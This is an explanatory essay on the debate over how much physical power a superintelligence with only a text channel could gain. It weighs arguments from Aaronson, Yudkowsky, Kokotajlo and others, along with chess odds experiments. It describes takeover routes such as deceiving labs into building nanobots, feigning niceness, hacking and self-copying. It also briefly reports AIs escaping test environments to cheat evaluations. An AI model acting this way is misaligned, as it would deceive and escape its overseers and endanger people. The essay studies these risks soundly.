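# How much could a superintelligence do on its own? The strong claim and its critics

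## The claim that intelligence alone is enough

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including social and strategic ones such as persuading, bargaining and planning. For some twenty years, people who study the risks of AI have argued about what such a system could do in the physical world if it started with only the computer it runs on and a text channel, a connection that only lets it send and receive messages. It would have no robots, money, laboratory or allies.

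Maximalists think a superintelligence could gain control of physical resources quickly and with little difficulty. Sceptics think it would get stuck, or at least slow down severely, because experiments take time and it would need materials and people's cooperation. A sceptic in this sense can still think AI is very dangerous. Scott Aaronson, who put the disagreement into its best-known form, is a sceptic who is worried about AI.

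Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, known for his work in quantum computing. In 2022 he began a year at OpenAI to work on the theory of AI safety. He does not doubt that machines could outthink people. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, he said that mundane things such as its energy supply and the width of the birth canal had limited the human brain. He said the arrival of much more intelligent problem-solvers would be an enormous event, as the arrival of humans was for the other animals.

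The best-known maximalist is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist who published long series of essays on reasoning and AI from the mid-2000s onwards. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, which has been the main home of the maximalist view. He has warned for decades that an AI might soon surpass human abilities and then kill everyone in pursuit of whatever strange goal it ended up with. He and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to make the case to a mass audience.

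### The eighth point

In November 2022, nearly halfway through his year at OpenAI, Aaronson wrote *Reform AI Alignment*, which divides the people who worry about AI into two camps. ("Alignment" is the problem of building very intelligent systems that act broadly in line with human values.) He borrowed the camps' labels half-jokingly from Judaism. The "Orthodox" camp consists of Yudkowsky, MIRI and those who share their outlook. The "Reform" camp, in which Aaronson placed himself, takes AI risk seriously but rejects several Orthodox tenets. He listed eight differences between the camps, of which seven concern matters such as public outreach and the norms of science, and the eighth concerns physical power.

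Orthodox believers, Aaronson wrote, are "maximalists about the power of pure, unaided superintelligence". They think it could find a way to seize all the machines and materials that a world takeover requires. An AI might, for instance, write to a laboratory online and trick the staff into making nanobots, microscopic robots that obey the AI. Reform believers answer that there are limits to what pure intelligence can achieve. Even if an AI existed that pursued its own goals, and those goals were bad for people, Aaronson would expect it to depend on a steady supply of electricity, reliable interfaces with physical machinery and "probably" human allies before it became much of a threat to humanity's survival.

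The word "probably" in that answer leaves open that an AI with enough robots might do without human friends. The word "before" means that the danger would come after the AI had the power supply, the machines and the allies, so people who watched for those would have some warning.

The comparison with high school annoyed several readers. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of alignment, replied under Aaronson's post that he was confusing intelligence with nerdiness. She argued that charisma is also a product of the mind, and that one AI could combine the talents of a brilliant scientist, a politician, a businessman and a military strategist. Aaronson asked why, in that case, winners of the Fields Medal (the top prize in mathematics) do not rule the world. He said that if the rich and powerful are the truly intelligent ones, we might as well drop the word "intelligence" and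 talk about the ability to gain wealth and power. Kosoy answered that in this debate "intelligence" had always meant the cognitive ability to attain one's goals, whatever they are. She cited a formal definition from 2007 by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Roughly, they score an agent by its average performance across a vast range of possible environments.

Either side can win this argument by its choice of definition. If intelligence means success at getting what one wants, then a superintelligence gets what it wants by definition, and we learn nothing about laboratories or power stations. Defining intelligence as only skill at puzzles makes the maximalist look foolish for no good reason. Kosoy's qualifier "cognitive" avoids both problems. It counts persuasion and strategy as part of intelligence but excludes inherited money and a strong body, and it leaves open how far cognitive skills can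 take an agent.

Aaronson rejected the correction. When he wrapped up the discussion, he denied confusing the two senses of the word and wrote that he believed they were connected. Most big companies employ people smarter than the chief executive. Those who rise to the top seem to have something else, close to the ability to signal credibly to a large enough faction that they share its values, and a lack of intelligence sometimes helps with that. Kosoy asked whether this ability isn't itself the product of some cognitive algorithm. In people it surely is in part, though she allowed that background and luck also play a role. The answer is much less clear for an AI with no background at all.

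### How hard are the missing pieces to get?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, answered Aaronson point by point from the Orthodox side and called the eighth point a mischaracterisation. He wrote that "of course" an AI needs a power source to exist and must eventually interface with the physical world. The Orthodox position is that a smart enough AI would get those things "fairly easily", for instance by playing dumb, pretending to be nice and then using its powers of persuasion or hacking. Kokotajlo suspected that the crux might be how hard Aaronson thought it would be for the AI to find human allies. He granted that the two camps also disagree about the limits of pure intelligence. But he thought it fairer to say that they disagree about which takeover scenarios (in which one AI, or many together, gain control of the world against the will of humans)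 are realistic, and how seriously to take the chance that humans lose in a way they did not anticipate.

Aaronson replied that he knew the Orthodox accept the need for power, factories and interfaces, but he saw these as "tremendous difficulties". He said that for fifteen years he had read comments by Yudkowsky in which the AI emails instructions to an unwitting laboratory, the laboratory makes the nanobots, and the story is over. He thought it much more likely than Yudkowsky does that this last step hides "enormous bottlenecks". A bottleneck here is an input, such as experiments or factory time, that limits progress no matter how much thinking is available.

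That is Aaronson's paraphrase, and it is slightly comic, but Kokotajlo said in his second reply that he expected the nanobots too, if people let AIs improve themselves to superintelligence and then connect them to the Internet. He added that this might happen a little more slowly than in the story.

Aaronson and Kokotajlo agree that an AI needs physical resources, but disagree about how hard they are to get and how long it would take. Aaronson wrote that for at least the next century he saw AI as "severely limited by its interfaces with the physical world". He thought even a hostile AI would work mostly through dangers we already know about, such as pandemics and nuclear weapons. He guessed that an AI able to destroy the world with the help of bad humans would come decades before one that could do it without them. He proposed that a rise in AI capability should count as "FOOM", the slang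 for an explosive rise, if it takes a year or less, and not if it takes a decade or more, with anything between indeterminate. He put himself firmly among those who do not expect FOOM. Kokotajlo was fairly confident that the rise would take less than a decade and thought it could easily take less than a year. He said he would be a Reformist himself if he were confident it would take more than a decade, and that the Reform position would be right "pretty much across the board" if superhuman AI were a hundred years away.

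Neither man argued at length for his estimate of the physical difficulty. Another commenter, Zack M. Davis, asked how well people in 1922 would have predicted what machines would be unable to do in 2022, which is a fair objection to the estimate of a century. Kokotajlo could point to models of how fast AI improves, but these are little help in estimating how fast a laboratory can build an unfamiliar machine. He admitted that he did not know what the physical limits are, and offered an analogy with speedrunning, the sport of finishing video games as fast as possible. People think a certain time is unbeatable, and then someone beats it with a loophole in the game's physics. But speedrunners typically find their loopholes by playing the game over and over, and repeated trial is one of the things sceptics say an AI with only a text channel would lack.

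Much also depends on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. Aaronson told Filan that if AI jumped from systems like those of 2023 to ones that secretly plot, bide their time and then destroy humanity in one move, he would tend to agree with Yudkowsky that we are doomed, but he did not find that jump plausible. He expected AIs to attempt deception early and do it badly, which would let people watch the skill develop and work on defences.

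Aaronson's views have changed since then, though less on this point than on others. *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, a follow-up to his 2022 post, put the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central causal role in human extinction at around 2 per cent. We can infer little about bottlenecks from that estimate, because his reasons were mostly about goals. He doubted that a vastly intelligent mind would devote itself to something as stupid as making paperclips. His later *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written after he read a draft of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, said that any empirically minded person should be moving towards their beliefs. He still balked at the part where the AI, having copied itself across the Internet and built robot factories, releases self-replicating nanotechnology that consumes the surface of the earth in hours or days. He felt there had to be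 practical bottlenecks that the book had not entirely accounted for. He did not name one, so his objection should be treated as a well-informed reader's strong hunch.

By September 2026 he had conceded much more. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘The Fate of Humanity’ Category*, a running collection of his blog posts, said that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilization and that he himself had been wrong. His concession was about how much AI matters and about warning signs that had come true, and he did not mention laboratories, power supplies or factories in it. A month earlier he had remarked that AIs were now breaking out of their test environments and hacking into servers, but that they did so to cheat on evaluations and had so far not shut down or destroyed any real-world infrastructure.

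### Three meanings of "unaided"

Some of the quarrel comes from the word "unaided", which can describe quite different situations.

Read literally, "pure, unaided superintelligence" means an AI that never gets any outside resources and whose writing nobody acts on. Ilio, a commenter on Aaronson's post, used the image of an impotent brain in a vat to sum up the view of the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had earlier debated superintelligence with Aaronson. Nobody in the exchange claims that such an AI could take over the world. Even the nanobot example stops fitting once the laboratory starts work, because the AI then has outside help. But the phrase invites the literal reading, and Kokotajlo was objecting to that reading when he said that of course an AI needs power and interfaces.

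In the other version of the claim, the AI starts with nothing and gets what it needs by its own efforts, including by tricking, hiring or persuading people to help. Aaronson attributes this view to Yudkowsky, and Kokotajlo defended it in his first reply. A commenter named Donald stated it perhaps most clearly. He agreed with Aaronson that an AI would need humans to build its robot army before it was much of a threat. But he argued that once a superintelligence is running, it will find some humans to trick or persuade, so the only time to intervene is before anyone switches it on. If he is right, Aaronson's three requirements give no usable warning. Aaronson replies to this view by pointing to bottlenecks. If they are real, there could be enough time to act between switching the AI on and losing control of it.

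People might also hand the resources over. Kosoy expected this if AI improves slowly. Humans would gradually put AI in charge of everything because it does the work better and more cheaply, patch whatever goes wrong, and finally face an AI civilization that already runs the machinery they need to survive. She called the question of whether an AI could take over from minimal resources "a relatively minor point", because it matters for laboratories' safety rules but the case for existential risk doesn't depend on it. Gustavo Lacerda asked how Aaronson could be so sure that people were not already giving AI the stable power source, interfaces and allied humans on his list. Aaronson's greater fear was that bad people would ally themselves with AI, and they too would supply what it lacks.

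Kokotajlo moved from one of these views to another without saying so. When Aaronson pressed him on how an AI would obtain factories and power, his second reply was that he expected humans to "readily give AIs control" of them, and he asked whether Aaronson imagined that humanity would coordinate to keep AIs under close guard. Aaronson did not return to the question in the thread. It is a good question and may be the most important one for policy. But if people connect AI to the power grid to save money, that is evidence about people and markets, and very little evidence about whether a superintelligence could have gained the same access through a text channel. A sceptic could also be right about every bottleneck and still see AI in control of the machinery because people had connected it.

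The two cases are hard to distinguish when an AI behaves well in order to be trusted with more. One test is whether people would have given the same resources to a less capable system that was simply useful. If so, superior intelligence does not explain how the AI got them. The strong claim, on which maximalists and sceptics disagree, is about an AI that starts with its own computation and a text channel and obtains everything else itself.

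### What such an AI would have to do

A commenter who signed as Pipsterate laid out the maximalist story under Aaronson's post in four stages. AI becomes smarter than humans in a fully general sense; it upgrades itself again and again without significant delay; it reaches something like godlike intelligence; and godlike intelligence translates perfectly into godlike power. Pipsterate found the opening stage plausible and had doubts about everything after it. The last stage packs nearly the whole physical question into one line. Spelled out, the strong claim asks an AI to do most of these things:

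- **Learn from little data:** work out how the world behaves from the information it already has, with few new experiments.
- **Improve itself:** become much more capable through better software, without waiting for more hardware.
- **Win people over:** persuade, pay or deceive humans through messages alone.
- **Act through networks:** break into other computers, copy itself onto them and use what they control.
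- **Design new technology:** produce plans for unfamiliar machines that work when somebody builds them.
- **Obtain physical means:** secure electricity, factories and robots that keep running when people want them to stop.

Some of these can replace others. An AI that is persuasive enough might rent an ordinary factory and never design anything new. One that can break into bank accounts may not need to be as persuasive. Only the last item has no substitute, and Kokotajlo and Aaronson agree on that.

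The odds depend heavily on whether one step can substitute for another. If, to use invented numbers, an AI needs all six steps and has an independent 80 per cent chance at each, it succeeds about 26 per cent of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself six times). If either persuasion or hacking will do, the figure rises to about 39 per cent, and each further alternative raises it again. Telling the story as one long chain therefore favours the sceptic, while the maximalist benefits from pointing to the number of routes. The steps are also unlikely to be independent. A mind that far outclasses people at one of them would probably be strong at several, which favours the maximalist, but a shared constraint such as slow laboratory work would hold up several at once.

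If Aaronson is right that AIs will deceive clumsily before they deceive well, an early failure could also alert the people who control the power switch. The chance of success at a later step would then depend on how they responded.

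## Does more intelligence always bring more power?

Maximalists base much of their confidence about laboratories and factories on a general argument about intelligence, and they rarely defend the strong claim step by step. They argue that humans dominate other animals because humans are more intelligent, and that human intelligence is nowhere near the highest possible. They conclude that a much more intelligent agent could dominate us as we dominate other animals.

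The classic argument that intelligence brings power is MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2007. He describes early humans, with soft fingers and no tools, entering a world of predators with claws and prey with shells and venom, where no species has an ultimate weapon. They find no steel lying around, and their bodies cannot get hot enough to melt metal. An observer would have thought it absurd that they might one day build fighter jets, and even more absurd that they might edit DNA, which is far too small for fingers to grip. Yudkowsky then questions the assumption that an AI could do nothing interesting over the Internet until a programmer builds it a robot body. To people who wonder where an AI would get money, he replies that the first humans did not find dollar bills in the forest either.

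The observer cannot see a path from soft fingers to steel, so he wrongly concludes that there isn't one. He also underestimates how quickly things can change, because he judges by evolution, in which little changes in a year. The essay is right to warn against both mistakes, but it gives no reason to think that a path exists from every starting point. Early humans had hands and still needed hundreds of thousands of years, so their success is weak evidence about what a mind could do in a few months with only a text channel.

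The claim that minds could far surpass ours has better support. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky argues from genetics that all humans have almost the same mental machinery. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genetic parts, and half the population carried each of them. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten (0.5 to the power of ten), which is too rare for natural selection to favour the parts. Complex machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a species, and Einstein cannot have had much of it that the rest of us lack. If that is right, we can learn little about minds with a different design from the gap between an average person and Einstein. The argument doesn't establish how far above us the limit lies, or how much power each increase in intelligence would bring.

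In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to break this power down into six "cognitive superpowers": improving AI systems, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI that was good enough at the first could use it to gain the other five.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, two sceptical computer scientists who place themselves in Aaronson's Reform camp, check a list like this item by item in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They point out that hacking, research and productive work are jobs for engineers, scientists and middle managers, who do not run companies or countries. Improving AI, they suggest, might depend mainly on getting more hardware. They doubt that extra intelligence helps much with manipulation, because it does little to help a person talk a dog out of a bone. Their main argument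 is about strategic planning over long horizons. The point about jobs is the weakest of these, because a skilled hacker can cripple a company without running it.

### Brains, culture and charisma

Barak and Edelman emphasize that humans had roughly their present brains for a very long time before they had much power. By their figures, the scientific revolution led to a ten-thousandfold rise in economic output, and the people who achieved it had the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors. Newton's advantage over Archimedes was that he lived later and could build on more of other people's work. On this view, human dominance comes mainly from language, writing and the number of people who share what they know, and a lone mind could not repeat it just by thinking harder.

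François Chollet, the creator of the Keras neural network library, had pushed the point further in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system of body, environment and culture. In his view, a smart human who grows up in the jungle is only a hairless ape, and an AI with a superhuman brain in a human body in today's world would probably achieve no more than a smart person does. He also argued that general intelligence does not exist, which he took to be proved by the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems.

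The theorem is true but nearly irrelevant, and Yudkowsky explains why with Laplace's rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of landing heads. That is one half before any flips and five sixths after four heads and no tails. With enough flips, the rule's predictions approach the bias of any coin, and if the coin is fair they are only slightly worse than assuming even odds. The theorem averages over every possible sequence of flips, and almost all of those have no pattern, whereas the real world is full of patterns. An agent is general in the sense that matters if it does well on the kinds of pattern the world contains. Aaronson, who sides with the sceptics on many other points, called the appeal to this theorem "not a promising sign".

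Chollet's point about upbringing is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky grants that a mind needs some experience to master a problem, but he sees no reason to think it needs a lot. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that became far better at Go than any human after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games. However, a Go program can play any number of games and return to any position to try a different move. Barak and Edelman note that nobody can do this in the real world, where a failed experiment uses up time and materials.

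The jungle comparison also fits today's AI badly, because an AI trained on text starts with much of the culture that people have written down. Barak and Edelman assumed that future systems would learn from about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person reading ten pages a day roughly half a million years. (They wrote 5 million, which looks like a slip.) Such an AI still lacks whatever nobody wrote down, which may include much of what technicians know about running a laboratory.

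Chollet also argued that if intelligence brought power, people with exceptionally high IQs would take over the world, and they do not. Aaronson made the point more briefly when he quipped that pure intelligence has its limits, just as in high school. Barak and Edelman support the argument with cognitive scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Medical doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average man. The chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above it but earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average. But the executives' scores also rise with company size, from about 0.4 in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 in the largest, so intelligence does seem to help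 a bit, even over this narrow range.

Yudkowsky replies that nobody infers from the smartest chimpanzee's failure to build rockets that no human can walk on the Moon. He had also answered Aaronson's high-school quip in 2007, fifteen years before Aaronson made it. People say that success takes more than intelligence, he wrote, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain". Vanessa Kosoy told Aaronson much the same thing. They are right that an army test misses many of the mental skills that bring power, but their reply also means maximalists must show that AI will have those skills too, and an AI that can win a Fields Medal might be years away from one that can win an election.

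In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues that power comes from outside the brain. A head of state, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government as legitimate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and doubts that a single AI will out-think the world.

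A commenter replied that one AI could have the strengths of a group as well, because it can run as thousands of nearly identical copies that work towards the same goals. That seems right, though the copies would still need people willing to trade with them or obey them. The larger group also doesn't always win. Yudkowsky recalls that Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of people in a single game of chess, even though they chose their moves together in an online forum and had four chess masters to lead them.

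Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, rejects the idea of a mind that is simply smarter than ours. *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, lists five assumptions that he thinks have no evidence: that AI is already getting smarter than us at an exponential rate, that it will have a general-purpose intelligence like our own, that we can make human intelligence in silicon, that intelligence can grow without limit, and that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

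The strong claim doesn't need several of these assumptions. An AI could be far ahead of us without thinking like a human or being infinitely intelligent. Kelly asks what evidence there is that humans are not already at the maximum. But the birth canal limited how large our brains could grow, and it would be a strange coincidence if brains of that size had reached the highest intelligence possible for any mind.

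Kelly's objection to a single scale of intelligence is better. Squirrels remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, and Kelly expects AIs that beat us at many things but no single AI that beats us at everything. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's related distinction between superintelligence and "savant" AI, which is superhuman in some areas and far below people in others. A savant AI could still be very dangerous if it excelled at hacking. Yudkowsky points out that we can see that only humans have nuclear weapons without settling whether a human is smarter than an octopus in some absolute sense.

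Kelly calls the belief that only a lack of thinking power holds progress back "thinkism". He argues that no mind could work out how the human body ages just by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because the answer depends on experiments that nobody has done yet.

Maciej Ceglowski, a web developer, used jokes to make the sceptical case. In a 2016 talk, which Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarises, he said that Stephen Hawking, for all his brilliance, could not talk a cat into a carrier. But an AI with a text channel would be dealing with people, who, unlike cats, understand language and work for money. People of ordinary intelligence get cats into carriers by using their hands, so the joke is better evidence for Aaronson's point about physical interfaces than for the view that intelligence is of little use. Ceglowski also called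 AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", because it is fun to think about and out of reach of experiment. Experiment is no longer entirely out of reach, because chess players have been testing one part of the question.

### Playing without a piece

If you play chess against Magnus Carlsen, you can be very confident that he will win, even though you can't predict his moves. If you could predict them, you would be as good as he is. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to their book. It is the standard maximalist answer to people who ask exactly how a superintelligence would beat them.

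The Elo system, which chess players use to rate themselves, turns the prediction into a number. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent. A lead of 750 points gives about 98.7 per cent, since 10^(−1.875) is about 0.013. We can calculate this without knowing anything about the moves.

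However, the formula assumes that both players start with the same pieces. An AI with only a text channel would face people who already have power stations, factories and armies. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that skill can make up for missing resources. Even if Carlsen gives up a rook, they write, you will probably still lose unless you are a chess master. Chess players call such a handicap "odds", and games at odds let us measure how much skill a given piece is worth.

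titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tried this with Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. titotal is a pseudonymous blogger and a casual player with a rating of about 1100, which gives a chance of roughly one in 1.3 million in an even game. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half the time. Without a rook it was a nightmare to play against, and titotal needed some fifty games to get a single win.

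Against an engine that started without its queen, titotal's method was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual piece values, titotal began with 39 points of material to the engine's 30. Exchanging all the bishops and knights evenly would make this 27 to 18, which raises the lead from 30 to 50 per cent and leaves the engine fewer pieces for tricks. titotal concluded that there is always some imbalance of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome.

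Stockfish was a poor engine for the test because it looks for the best move against an opponent who makes no mistakes, and a player without a queen loses to such an opponent whatever it does. titotal suspected that a grandmaster might do better at odds by setting traps for a particular human. The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine, later built something similar by training special networks for odds games to play as if the opponent is strong but makes human mistakes. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the project, says that Leela also avoids even exchanges wherever it plausibly can.

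The results changed quickly. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon played a match against Komodo, an older engine, which started each game without a knight. Smerdon, in *Knight Slays Dragon*, recalls that he gave the piece back almost at once in the opening game and that Komodo crushed him. He won the other five. These are the main results for Leela since then:

| Date | Opponent | Leela's handicap | Speed | Leela's result |
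|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | a knight | fast | 2 wins, 2 draws, 6 losses |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | a knight | fast | 6 wins, 7 draws, 1 loss |
| By mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | a knight | blitz | won 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | a rook | blitz | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | a rook | classical | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
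| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | a queen for a knight | blitz | lost 14–20 |

Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings. According to *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025), the big change between their matches was that Leela had switched from an ordinary network to one for odds games. Nakamura is among the best blitz players in the world, and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that he was surprised to lose at rook odds, especially by such a margin. At queen odds he drew a match of bullet chess, which is faster than blitz. In the 2026 challenge (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, 2026), masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the two speeds on offer, and only Xiong finished with more wins than losses.

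Longer games favour the humans. In Jerusalem each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer. Leela still scored 71 per cent against opponents with an average rating of 2166, and everyone who beat it had a move accuracy of at least 97 per cent. But Kaufman estimates in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) that strong players at rook odds are about 600 rating points better at this speed than at blitz. He thinks that in a slow game, a player rated about 2400 would now break even with Leela at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 would do so at knight odds.

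The record of chess played at odds gives maximalists some support, because people underestimated what an engine could do. According to Kaufman, nobody imagined when the project began that an engine would crush grandmasters after starting without a rook. titotal had found a real limit for Stockfish, but a network with a better model of human mistakes went well beyond it. The value of an extra piece also depends on the skill of the player who has it. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that a knight is worth around a thousand rating points to a master and perhaps fifty to an average eight-year-old. By analogy, the factories and armies that people control would help them against an AI only to the extent that people could use them competently and together.

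The extra time supports the sceptics, as does the fact that a big enough handicap still beats the stronger player. titotal also thinks a rogue AI caught early could face a far greater disadvantage than a missing queen, since it would depend on people for its electricity and servers and could not stop a missile by thinking. titotal's readers replied that a superintelligence would keep quiet until it was sure of winning. Chess cannot test that, because both players know when the game has started. Chess also leaves out inventing new tools and bribing people on the other side, which might help the smarter side in real life. The odds games show that skill can make up for a surprising amount of missing material in one closed game, but not how large a handicap an AI with a text channel would face.

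### How far ahead can anyone see?

Barak and Edelman base their main argument on the fact that people who run companies or countries, unlike chess players, do not know exactly what each decision will do. They argue that the further ahead anyone tries to predict, the less a sophisticated method gains over a simple rule of thumb, as happens in weather forecasting, until everybody is guessing. Superior intelligence should therefore help a great deal with tasks whose results people can soon check, such as designing a bridge, and much less with a ten-year plan to take over the world.

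The mathematics of chaos makes this precise for some systems. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If you measure the starting state with an error δ, the error after a time t is about δ multiplied by e^(λt), where λ (the Lyapunov exponent) measures how fast errors grow. A forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size Δ, and solving for the time at which that happens gives the prediction horizon:

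T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Because of the logarithm, better measurement adds little time to the horizon. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so making the initial error a million times smaller adds only 13.8/λ. Suppose, as an invented example, that errors double every two days. A million-fold improvement then adds about 40 days. For the atmosphere, even this overstates the gain, because errors grow faster on small scales than on large ones. The same limit would apply to a superintelligence. Its intelligence would not help without better measurements, which come from instruments.

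But an agent can often control something without predicting it far ahead. A driver cannot predict where every car will be in ten minutes, but can still get home by correcting the steering along the way. An AI could also choose plans that do not depend on chaotic details, or limit its opponents' options. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence would not be omniscient. It would only need to make fewer mistakes than its human opponents, who face the same chaos.

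Barak and Edelman have a partial answer to this. They think an AI with long-term goals should be compared with humans who have powerful AI tools for short-term tasks. These humans could also correct course quickly and use the tools to secure their computers against attack. This is a good answer if the tools arrive first and people keep control of them. One reader objected that Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every long-term strategy, since an AI needs to find only one that works. Another pointed out that scientists make long-term plans too. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, well before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

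Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position in between. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) treats intelligence as one input to production and asks what limits how much more an agent can achieve as its intelligence increases and the other inputs stay the same. He lists five limits. Processes in the outside world, such as the growth of cells and animals, take time. The data needed to solve a problem may not exist. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than we can. Laws, habits and people's reluctance to change hold back progress. Finally, nothing can break the laws of physics.

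Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by designing faster experiments. He guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. That is about ten times the normal pace, but still much slower than the story in which an AI emails a laboratory and soon has nanobots. His estimate also assumes that the AI has plenty of help from people, who let it direct laboratory work.

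In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw predictions from the sceptical view. They think there are few real-world tasks in which human limitations matter so much that AI could leave people far behind, as it has in chess. They predict that AI will not forecast events such as elections meaningfully better than trained humans, particularly teams using simple software, because they think most of the remaining error comes from the unpredictability of the events themselves. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

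The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI models with human forecasters in an ongoing test called ForecastBench. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. In October 2025 the best model scored about 0.10, and a group of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at prediction, scored about 0.08. The gap had been closing, and a linear projection had the best model matching the superforecasters in late 2026, with wide uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would still hold if AI only matched the superforecasters, because they deny only that it will pull clearly ahead. Their prediction would fail if AI kept improving at the same rate for some years after that.

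Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. They want policy to prevent increases in capability from turning into power, for instance by limiting what AI systems can do without human approval. This makes sense if power is something that people grant, as Patel's head of state suggests. The title of another essay, *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, hints at how a maximalist would answer. Privilege escalation is a hacker's term for turning limited access to a computer into full control of it. The essay contrasts the power people have in themselves with the power others give them. An AI that was good enough at deception or hacking might use the first kind of power to take power that nobody had agreed to give it.

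## Learning the laws of nature from very little data

An AI with only a text channel cannot measure anything itself. To learn how some part of the world works, it must infer this from data it already has or get somebody to collect more. The strong claim therefore depends partly on how much a very intelligent mind could learn from little data.

Yudkowsky gave the maximalist answer in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 by our standards and one person in a thousand has the potential of an Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, about one every second. Each becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, and astronomers record the sequence as a string of bits.

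The string is far from random, since each group of 32 bits closely resembles the next. After about five hours the pattern nearly repeats, starting at bit 16,385. Since 16,384 is 32 times 512, the analysts arrange the message in rows of 512 cells of 32 bits each. The result looks like a picture, except that neighbours in a row resemble each other more than neighbours in a column do, which shouldn't happen in an ordinary flat image. The stars stop after a month and a half, leaving a grid of 256 rows, or 4,194,304 bits.

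After physicists spend ten years on this one grid, two theories survive. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. In the other, it is a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change according to a simple rule. Fitting a theory to known data is easy, so the physicists also show bright students only the first 32 rows and check whether the students' theories predict the other 224.

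Then a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits show that the five-dimensional objects have moved slightly and that the automaton theory is wrong. A third grid, ten years later, shows how the motion is changing, and the physicists have to revise their equations heavily. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". He allows that it might still rank Newtonian mechanics higher, but says it would be actively considering Einstein's theory. He adds that it might even guess the theory from the first frame, if it could see how a blade of grass bends.

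There is a reason for the number three. Positions in two frames give a speed, and positions in three give an acceleration. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the apple's heights in three frames separated by a time Δt, then

a = (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / Δt²

A webcam would give only a rough estimate of the acceleration. If it takes 30 frames a second and each height is uncertain by a millimetre, the uncertainty in the acceleration is √6 × 0.001 × 30², or about 2.2 metres per second squared, more than a fifth of the true value of 9.8. Three frames would show that the apple is speeding up, but the superintelligence would need at least a fourth to check that the acceleration is constant.

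A story can't be evidence about inference, because its author decides which theories are right. But even in this story, the humans achieve less than its moral suggests. They eventually outwit the senders, who turn out to be rather dim aliens, and build nanomachines in the aliens' world. Yet thousands of years after the first grid, they still don't fully know the aliens' physics. They learn more of it by reading a few of the aliens' physics papers, so even a planet of people as intelligent as Einstein relies on experiments that others did.

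### What a bit of data can do

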